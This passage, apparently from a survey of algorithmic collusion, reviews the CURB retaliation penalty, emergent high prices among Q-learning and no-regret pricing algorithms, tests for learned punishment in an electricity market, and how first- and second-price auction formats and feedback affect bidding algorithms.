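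Sivachandran and Paleja's method uses a result about repeated games. A collusive arrangement could prescribe a different response to every possible deviation, but Abreu (1988) showed in *On the Theory of Infinitely Repeated Games with Discounting* that almost all of this complexity is unnecessary. A simple plan for *n* players contains *n* + 1 paths, which are sequences of actions for everyone to follow. One path describes normal behaviour, and each of the others describes the punishment of a particular player.

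Whenever a player deviates alone, everybody switches to the start of that player's punishment path, whatever the size of the deviation. If the player deviates again during the punishment, the punishment starts over. Such a plan is a simple penal code if nobody can ever gain by departing from it, even while punishing or being punished. Abreu proved that any path players can sustain in a subgame-perfect equilibrium, one whose threats are all credible, can also be sustained by a simple penal code.

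A harsh punishment is more credible if it restarts whenever a seller refuses to carry it out. Suppose that after any undercut in the first section's example, both sellers charge so little for one period that they earn nothing, then return to the high price. An undercut gains 5 and costs 10 in the next period, so it is unprofitable if δ is at least 0.5. A seller that refused to charge the very low price might earn 3 instead of nothing, but the punishment would restart and cost it 10 a period later, so it takes part if δ is at least 0.3. This punishment therefore sustains collusion at a δ of 0.5, whereas permanent reversion to the one-shot Nash price requires 0.56.

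### Measuring and penalising retaliation

Any punishment requires sellers to behave differently after an undercut. Sivachandran and Paleja measure this difference by the total variation distance between how often an algorithm chooses each price after its rival has undercut and how often it chooses that price otherwise. They add up the absolute differences across all prices and divide by two.

Suppose an algorithm charges the high price 90% of the time after its rival charges the high price, but only 30% of the time after its rival undercuts, and otherwise charges the low price. The frequencies of the high and low prices each differ by 0.6 between the two situations, so the distance is half their sum of 1.2, or 0.6. The distance is 0 if the algorithm ignores its rival and 1 if there is no price it charges in both situations.

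Their method, called CURB, subtracts a penalty from the profit that the algorithm learns from:

reward = profit − *w* × distance,

where *w* is the weight of the penalty. The firm still receives its full profit, but the algorithm learns as if retaliation had cost it money.

Sivachandran and Paleja prove that a working punishment produces at least a certain minimum distance. Their main theorem then states that, if *w* is large enough, retaliation cannot be part of the outcome once learning has settled. The proof assumes that:

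- there are two sellers, each with a finite number of prices and limited profits;
- the collusive plan involves no randomness, and each algorithm's behaviour depends only on the current situation;
- the penalty uses the exact distance, and any errors in identifying undercuts are rare;
- the algorithms have settled on behaviour that forms a simple penal code.

The weight required is large. If undercuts are always correctly identified, *w* must exceed the range of possible profits divided by the minimum distance. In the first section's example, suppose a seller's profit ranges from 3, when its rival undercuts it, to 15, a range of 12. For a permanent price war, the minimum distance is 4/12, or one third, so *w* must exceed 36, although colluding sellers earn only 10 per period. Because the distance can never exceed 1, *w* must always exceed the full range of profits. In Calvano and colleagues'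 market, that range is about as large as one seller's monopoly profit. The largest weight in the experiments was half the monopoly profit, so the theorem covers none of the experiments.

The proof also has a gap, because it assumes that a settled algorithm has found the best of all possible policies after penalties, which Q-learning doesn't guarantee here. While an algorithm's behaviour stays the same, the penalty is a fixed charge in every period. Sivachandran and Paleja note that such a charge lowers the estimated value of every price equally, so the price with the highest value does not change. The charge therefore would not lead an ordinary Q-learning algorithm, which compares prices within each situation, to stop retaliating. The penalty may still work in practice because the measured distance keeps changing during learning, but the theorem does not establish that.

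Removing retaliation also doesn't guarantee low prices. Two algorithms that always charge the monopoly price have a distance of 0 and incur no penalty. Either could gain by undercutting the other, but might never learn this. Every 100 periods, CURB therefore trains each algorithm on five imaginary undercuts in which its rival keeps its price high. Sivachandran and Paleja call this belief injection and offer no proof that it works. They calculate the imaginary profits from the market's actual demand formula, which a real firm would have to estimate.

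### Results with Q-learning and neural networks

In Calvano and colleagues' market with two Q-learning sellers, the profit gain index averaged 0.88 over 20 training runs without CURB. With the weight *w* set at 0.2 of monopoly profit, the index fell to 0.003, and both sellers' prices were almost exactly at the one-shot Nash level. A weight of 0.05 had little effect, and 0.10 only partly reduced collusion.

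Both parts of the method were necessary. At a weight of 0.2, the penalty alone only partly reduced collusion, and the fabricated experiences alone had little effect. Much of the method's success therefore depends on the part that has no theoretical guarantee.

Sivachandran and Paleja also tested whether the penalty changed the response to an undercut by forcing one seller to cut its price. Without CURB, the other seller cut its price too, and both prices recovered within a few periods. With sellers trained using only the penalty, at a weight of 0.5, the other seller kept its price the same.

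The method also worked in other settings. With three sellers, a weight of 0.2 partly reduced collusion and a weight of 0.5 nearly eliminated it. In a Cournot market, where sellers choose quantities instead of prices, a weight of 0.5 brought the index to zero. Letting sellers see only a noisy market price, as in *Algorithmic collusion with imperfect monitoring*, only partly reduced the index. When neural networks replaced the tables, every weight tested reduced collusion substantially.

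CURB appeared to do slightly better than the two steering rules from the previous section, which left indices of 0.07 and 0.04. But Sivachandran and Paleja trained sellers under each steering rule and removed it before testing them, so their comparison shows what sellers retained from training, not how well steering works while it is in force.

### Penalties for ordinary competition

Tran and Yu pointed out that a seller that never colludes may also charge less after a rival cuts its price. CURB can penalise this response as heavily as a price war, because the distance measures how often prices differ, not by how much. An algorithm that always charges 10 after a high price and 9.90 after an undercut has a distance of 1, and so does one that always drops from 10 to 2.

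Sivachandran and Paleja point out that the penalty is zero when sellers always charge the one-shot Nash price. That price never changes in their simulations, but in a real market costs fall, and one seller often passes on the saving first. In the experiments, CURB counts any price below the median of the past 500 periods as an undercut, so it would penalise a rival for lowering its price too. CURB ignores cases where the rival's average price is higher after low prices than after high ones, but that doesn't help a rival that lowers its price for innocent reasons.

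An algorithm might avoid such penalties by ignoring its rivals. It would then keep its price high even if a new competitor entered with low prices, and its customers would pay more. Sivachandran and Paleja suggest that designers can define an undercut so that the penalty applies only to harmful coordination. Designers would then need to know in advance which responses are harmful, but a seller may match a price cut under either competition or collusion.

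Audits of pricing records can also mistake competition for collusion, or at least fail to clear a competitive algorithm. The computer scientist Jason Hartline and colleagues have proposed certifying algorithms whose recorded prices pass a test for competitive behaviour. Banerjee applied a version of this test to an algorithm built to compete, which charged about 1.471, very close to the one-shot Nash price. After 10,000 periods the test could not certify the algorithm, because the allowance for statistical uncertainty was about 481, far above the passing limit of 0.1.

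### Getting firms to adopt the penalty

CURB changes the pricing algorithm and leaves the market rules unchanged. Sivachandran and Paleja see this as an advantage because no central platform has to run it. But a firm has little reason to install it. A seller that keeps its price high while a rival undercuts it might earn 3 per period when it could earn 6 by responding. The fabricated experiences also teach the software that undercutting is safe, which costs the firm money if its rivals do retaliate.

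A regulator would therefore have to require the method and check repeatedly that firms use it, since a firm could switch off the penalty or retrain its algorithm after an inspection. Foreign sellers and small shops that buy their software from others would be especially hard to supervise. If only some firms complied, the others could undercut them without fear of a response. That would lower some prices, but it would also put firms that obeyed the rule at a disadvantage.

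The method also doesn't fit language models that set prices from written instructions, because they are not learning from a reward that a regulator could adjust. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, changed the profits that such models earn. Two sellers run by DeepSeek-V3.1 competed in the market that Fish and colleagues used, and a simulated regulator imposed expected damages for high prices. Under the prompt that produced the higher prices, the damages brought prices close to the one-shot Nash level. A warning in the prompt had a weaker effect, while adding an active competitor that priced at random lowered prices the most.

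Garra based the damages on a model by Joseph Harrington in which a fixed fine does not change the price a cartel eventually settles on, but damages that grow with the overcharge do. These damages do not depend on how a seller responds to its rivals, so they would not punish a firm merely for matching a price cut. However, the regulator has to estimate the competitive price, and if its estimate is too low, it would penalise sellers whose costs had risen.

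Sivachandran and Paleja leave open whether CURB could detect collusion that doesn't depend on punishment. Such collusion may be common. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, which uses a more modern learning method, learned punishments made a one-period undercut unprofitable in only 36% of simulations.

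## High prices that do not depend on punishment

A rule that stops sellers from retaliating lowers prices only if the threat of retaliation was keeping prices high. Algorithms can also arrive at high prices because they misjudge what a price cut would earn. Even a seller that judges this correctly may find a high price most profitable against a rival that never reacts to its prices.

### Experiments that move together

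In 2021 the economists Karsten Hansen, Kanishka Misra and Mallesh Pai described a case in which algorithms reach high prices without threats. As Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2025) explain in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, two identical algorithms with no randomness always try the same price at the same time. In the first section's example, each would earn 10 when both charge the high price and 6 when both charge the low one. Neither would ever observe the profit of 15 from undercutting alone, so both would settle on the high price.

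Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, show that algorithms can also fall into step when they experiment independently and at random. In one of their examples, two sellers with no costs choose between a price of 0.50 and a price of 2. Buyers go to the cheaper seller and buy 3 − *p* units in total at price *p*. Each seller earns 1 if both charge 2, and 0.625 if both charge 0.50. A seller that undercuts alone earns 1.25 and leaves the other with nothing. The sellers use Q-learning without memory and care only about immediate profit, so they can neither threaten each other nor respond to threats. Prices can still keep returning to 2:

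1. While both charge 2, each values that price at about 1. Occasional experiments with 0.50 earn 1.25, so the estimates for 0.50 slowly rise.
2. One seller's estimate for 0.50 passes 1, and it cuts its price. The other now sells nothing at 2 and soon cuts its price too.
3. Both earn only 0.625, and their estimates for 0.50 fall quickly.
4. Neither tries 2 often enough to learn that it would sell nothing there. Their estimates for 2 still reflect the time when both charged it, so both go back to it.

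Neither algorithm records the other's price, so hiding prices or names would change nothing, even though the cycle looks like a price war followed by forgiveness. Random matching might help, because the cycle relies on the same two algorithms cutting and raising their prices together.

More experimenting breaks the cycle, but only if there is a great deal of it. Banchio and Mantegazza calculate how much is needed in a game where two players can each put $2 into a pool, which is multiplied by *g* and shared equally. If the players start with the same estimates, cooperation can last as long as the share of rounds in which they choose at random is below 1 − √((2 − *g*)/*g*). When *g* is 1.8, each player earns $3.60 if both contribute, a player who keeps the $2 while the other contributes earns $3.80, and the threshold is two thirds of rounds. Simulations usually have players choose at random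 in a tenth of rounds or fewer.

A better remedy is for each algorithm to learn about all its options at the same speed. A seller that knows its rival's price and demand can calculate what every price would have earned. When both sellers charge 2, it calculates that 0.50 would have earned 1.25, so it cuts its price. Once both charge 0.50, it doesn't go back to 2, because that price would have earned nothing. In simulations by John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes, algorithms that learned this way competed, while those that updated only their estimate for the price they had charged did not. Banchio and Mantegazza prove the result for a broad class of algorithms. With 100 possible prices and identical goods, sellers that learn about every price end up at one of the two lowest prices above cost.

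### Price cuts that algorithms never try

An algorithm that experiments too little can miss a profitable price cut even if its experiments are not correlated with its rival's. Suppose it tries undercutting only early in training, when its rival often charges a low price too, and earns 6. It later earns 10 at the high price and stops experimenting, so it never learns that undercutting would now earn 15. Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin attributed the high prices in their simulations to this lack of experimentation. According to Arunachaleswaran and colleagues, the algorithms in this line of work had too little memory to make threats, but could still reach high prices when they could not explore fully. When they could, they priced competitively.

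Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found missed opportunities of this kind in Calvano and colleagues' market, where the algorithms do have memory. They switched off learning and calculated each algorithm's most profitable plan, given its partner's reactions. Switching to that plan would have raised an algorithm's profit by 17.5% on average. Both algorithms were already using their best plans in only one of 1,024 pairs.

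Less thorough exploration can also lower prices. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso divided the same price range into more steps without training the algorithms for longer, the algorithms got less practice in each situation. With 15 steps, the average price was 64% of the way from the Nash price to the monopoly price. It fell to 33% with 50 steps and 23% with 200. The algorithms had too little experience to coordinate well, although they still charged more than the Nash price.

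Similar results appear in financial markets. *Cooperation between Independent Market Makers* (Han, 2021) finds that algorithms without memory can learn wide spreads even when the narrowest spread is the only Nash equilibrium. *The Invisible Handshake* (Foscari, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2025) shows that learning alone can lead traders who own an asset to overprice it.

### Strategies without threats

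Both routes to high prices described so far depend on mistakes. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that high prices can also arise without mistakes or threats, although many economists hold that one or the other is required.

Suppose sellers A and B offer identical goods that cost nothing to supply. In each round a buyer who will pay up to 1 buys from the cheaper seller. A uses a no-regret algorithm, which means in the long run it earns at least as much, on average, as the best single price would have earned against the prices B charged. B ignores A and picks a price between 0 and 1 at random.

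If A charges *p*, it makes the sale with probability 1 − *p* and earns *p*(1 − *p*) on average, which is highest when *p* = 0.50. A therefore learns to charge 0.50 and earns 0.25 per round on average. B makes the sale half the time, at an average price of 0.25, and earns 0.125 per round. The buyer pays 0.375 on average, whereas the one-shot Nash price is close to zero.

B can do better with a different mix of prices. Suppose the probability that B charges more than *p* is 0.37/*p* for every *p* from 0.37 up to 1. A then earns 0.37 at any price in that range. A tiny adjustment to B's mix makes A prefer a price just under 1. Each seller then earns about 0.37, and the buyer pays about 0.74. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues confirmed this figure by computer for up to 200 price steps but have not proved it for every number of steps.

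The paper proves that if A uses any no-regret algorithm and B earns at least as much as it would by pricing at random, the average price stays above a fixed share of the monopoly price, however small the price steps. A also benefits. If B earns *c* per round on average, it must charge at least *c*/2 in at least a share *c*/2 of rounds. A could have charged *c*/2 throughout and won at least half of those sales, so its no-regret algorithm must earn it at least about *c*²/8. These guarantees are weak, since the amount the proof ensures for B is less than 1% of the monopoly price, but the results in the computed examples are far higher.

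The outcome can also be stable, meaning that neither seller can gain more than a negligible amount per round by switching to any other algorithm, including one that makes threats. This holds when A's algorithm meets a stricter standard called no swap regret and B plays its best fixed mix of prices against it. No swap regret means that A would not have earned noticeably more by replacing every instance of one price with another, which is essentially the no-internal-regret condition from the section on batch auctions.

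Hartline and colleagues and, separately, Sylvain Chassang and Juan Ortner have shown that prices become competitive if both sellers meet the stricter standard. Suppose the goods are identical, prices move in steps of 0.01, and the highest price that either seller keeps charging is 0.80. If, in the rounds when one seller charges 0.80, its rival sometimes does too, a price of 0.79 would have won the seller all of those shared sales instead of half. If the rival is always cheaper in those rounds, the seller sells nothing, and a low enough price would have won some sales. Either way the seller has swap regret, so 0.80 cannot last. The same argument then rules out each lower price down to 0.03.

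B does not meet this standard in the example where the buyer pays 0.74. A charges almost 1 in nearly every round, so if A's prices are held fixed, B could have earned far more by always charging slightly less than A. But A would have cut its price if B had done so. B therefore has a good reason to use an algorithm that fails the standard, and a regulator would have to impose the standard on every seller. Rules that delay or hide information about rivals' prices would not change B's strategy, because B never uses that information.

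### Whether the learned punishment is real

Calvano and colleagues forced one algorithm to undercut its rival. The rival cut its price and both prices then recovered, which they interpreted as punishment. Epivent and Lambin (2024) found that the same kind of algorithm also cuts its price after a rival raises its own. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso confirmed this by forcing one algorithm up to the monopoly price for a period. The rival's price fell from about 1.78 to about 1.51 on average, and it fell in 960 of 1,024 pairs. Human cartels are not known to punish members for charging more. In theory, though, a collusive plan can include punishment for any departure from the agreed price, so this test does not settle whether the algorithms' price cuts are punishment.

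Recovery after an undercut is also weak evidence of punishment. Once learning stops, each of the 225 possible pairs of past prices leads to exactly one next pair. In 914 of the 1,024 trained pairs of algorithms, every starting point led back to the same prices, so prices would have recovered after any disturbance. Even algorithms with random numbers in their tables returned to their earlier prices in 70% of trials, though they took nearly three times as long.

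Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also matched trained algorithms with a program that plays a grim trigger. Within four periods, 77% of the algorithms undercut it. This suggests that they had not learned to avoid punishment in general. But they may have undercut the program because it was unfamiliar, since such algorithms also do badly against unfamiliar opponents that never punish.

A more direct test is whether undercutting is profitable. A one-period price cut lost money in 92% of pairs, with an average immediate gain of 0.035 followed by later losses of 0.208. But the best plan, which could include a series of price changes, was profitable for nearly every algorithm. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that prices stay high because the algorithms never try the profitable plans, not because punishment deters them. However, an algorithm that explores at random mostly tries isolated price cuts,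 so a response that makes those cuts unprofitable may still help keep prices high during training. Calvano and colleagues' finding that algorithms without memory earned little more than Nash profit supports this.

Other studies report more punishment. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* reports a punishing response in every run that reached equilibrium play, but it excludes runs in which the tested undercut was profitable, which are the runs where punishment is most likely to be weak or absent. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) derives conditions under which Q-learning firms learn a grim trigger or a gradual return to high prices, which proves that they can learn to punish but not that they usually do. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) maps how pairs of algorithms move from one combination of prices to the next, and finds signs of punishment under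 some rules for updating prices but not others. However, one of those signs is that every path ends at the same high prices, which Lopes de Moraes and De Losso regard as a reason to doubt punishment.

Researchers could test how much retaliation matters for a market rule by training algorithms with and without the ability to retaliate, keeping everything else the same. Sivachandran and Paleja's penalty comes close to this test. On its own, it only partly reduced collusion, which suggests that retaliation accounts for only part of the high price.

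### Three tests in an electricity market

No single test separates collusion from other causes of high prices, so Seredyński and Tsaousoglou, whose study of learning bidders appeared in August 2026, used three. They simulated four generating companies that bid through neural networks, under 18 combinations of demand, costs and limits on transmission lines. The companies saw prices across the network but not each other's bids. The researchers selected three cases that had high prices, fairly stable bids and an incentive for at least one company to deviate. They then ran these tests:

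- They forced one company to maximise its immediate profit and watched whether the others lowered their bids and later raised them again.
- They retrained the companies with very little memory and almost no weight on future profit, which should make collusion much harder.
- They let the companies take turns choosing the most profitable bid, to see whether an early gain led to lower profits later.

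| Case | Forced deviation | Short memory and little patience | Taking turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low demand, large cost differences | Others cut their bids, then recovered | Bids did not consistently fall, but punishment disappeared | Early gains, generally lower profits later |
| Low demand, medium cost differences | Two of the three others clearly did so | Same | Early gains, lower profits for all later |
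| Medium demand, large cost differences | No clear punishment | Bids barely changed | No such pattern |

Seredyński and Tsaousoglou count all three tests as evidence of collusion in the two cases with low demand. The second test supports this less than their scoring suggests. Companies that remember almost nothing have little basis for responding to an earlier deviation, so one would expect punishment to disappear. It is more informative that bids stayed high without punishment. The researchers attribute this to power lines with limited capacity, which shield some generators from competition and make high bids profitable even for a company that cares only about today. In the third case, they attribute the high price to this market power alone. More transmission capacity would address it, but a rule that prevented retaliation would not.

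### First-price and second-price auctions

When algorithms misjudge their options, an auctioneer can change how much its rules help them learn. In *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022) simulated two Q-learning bidders competing for an object that each valued at 1. The bidders could bid from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05, and collusion here means low bids. They had no memory of past auctions and learned only from their own results. Each of the 1,000 runs lasted a million auctions.

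In second-price auctions, where the winner pays the losing bid, both bidders learned to bid 0.95, the one-shot Nash level. In first-price auctions, where the winner pays its own bid, the average price was 0.24, although the Nash bid is 0.90 or 0.95.

The explanation resembles Banchio and Mantegazza's cycle. Suppose two algorithms each value the item at 1 and bid 0.30 in a first-price auction. Each wins half the time and earns 0.35 on average. If one raises its bid to 0.35, it wins every time and earns 0.65, and the other earns nothing until it also bids 0.35. Each then earns 0.325 on average. Both algorithms still have a higher profit estimate for 0.30, so they drift back to it.

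Banchio and Skrzypacz tested several possible reasons why this does not happen in second-price auctions. One was that a second-price auction has a simple best strategy, bidding what the object is worth. Bidding less never reduces the price the winner pays and may lose a profitable purchase, while bidding more risks paying too much. But bidders also competed fully when the price depended mostly on the losing bid and slightly on the winning one, even though bidding the full value is no longer best in such auctions. The difference also remained when bidders could experiment only with neighbouring bids. Starting them at low bids did not remove it, because with enough experimenting they returned to 0.95 in the second-price auction.

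The evidence best supports another explanation, based on what the winner can save by bidding less. In a first-price auction, the winner can save money by lowering its bid until it is just above its rival's, so when the two next bid the same amount, that amount tends to be low. The winner of a second-price auction saves nothing by bidding less.

Banchio and Skrzypacz then changed what bidders learn after a first-price auction. A bidder that learns the highest rival bid can calculate what each of its own possible bids would have earned. After both bidders have moved to 0.35, each can see that 0.30 would have earned nothing and 0.40 would have earned 0.60. Bids then climb instead of drifting back, and in 500 simulations they ended close to the Nash level. Google made a similar change in 2019, when it moved its display-advertising auctions from second-price to first-price and began telling bidders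 the minimum bid they had needed to win.

### How well the auction results hold up

Later work has narrowed these findings. *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* (2023) shows that the low bids depend on the Q-tables' initial values. To encourage early experiments, Banchio and Skrzypacz set these values far above any profit a bidder could earn. Bids were also significantly higher when a Q-learning bidder faced a different kind of algorithm.

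The March 2026 version of *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* varied many settings at once. For Q-learning bidders with fixed values, the choice between first-price and second-price auctions made almost no difference to revenue, while the number of bidders changed it by about 11% of the average. Second-price auctions raised more revenue from contextual bandits, algorithms that adjust their bids to what they currently observe, but first-price auctions raised more from the budget-spreading software common on large platforms. An auctioneer that wants to raise revenue therefore needs to know what software its bidders use before it picks a format.

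Second-price auctions do not always prevent collusion either. Banchio and Mantegazza simulated two advertisers that used Q-learning to decide which of three search terms to bid on in second-price auctions. Bidding on all three was always best for each advertiser individually. Yet in 18 of 50 runs, each did not bid on the other's brand name, which raised their average profit from 0.3 to 0.6 per round.

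The case for auctions in which truthful bidding is best is stronger when bidders also get feedback. The best bid in these auctions does not depend on what anyone else does. Banchio and Mantegazza prove that an algorithm will find this bid if it learns at the same speed about every possible bid and every combination of rival bids continues to occur now and then. This holds whatever algorithms the other bidders use. In a first-price auction, the best bid changes whenever a rival changes its own, so their guarantee requires all bidders to learn this way.

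### How much feedback to give

Telling bidders the lowest bid that would have won conflicts with the usual advice to hide information from sellers that might punish each other. Banchio and Skrzypacz, who propose this disclosure, warn that it could backfire if bidders used algorithms that remember past bids, because the bidders could learn to take turns winning.

Second-price auctions are especially vulnerable to such turn-taking. The bidder whose turn it is can bid 0.95 while the other bids 0.05, so the winner pays 0.05. The other bidder could at best tie at 0.95 and earn almost nothing, so it has little reason to cheat. With the 19 possible bids in the simulations, this arrangement holds for any discount factor δ above about 0.03, whereas taking turns in a first-price auction requires a δ of about 0.63. In theory, then, patient bidders with memory can exploit second-price auctions more easily,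 even though that format did best against algorithms without memory.

An auctioneer can limit the risk by revealing only what bidders need to judge their own options. Banchio and Mantegazza show that for any auction in which truthful bidding is best, it is enough to tell each bidder what it could have obtained with other bids and at what price. For a single object, this is the minimum bid needed to win. When there are many bidders, a bidder cannot tell from this figure who made the highest rival bid or what the other rivals bid. When there are only two, the figure is the rival's exact bid, so each can monitor the other perfectly.
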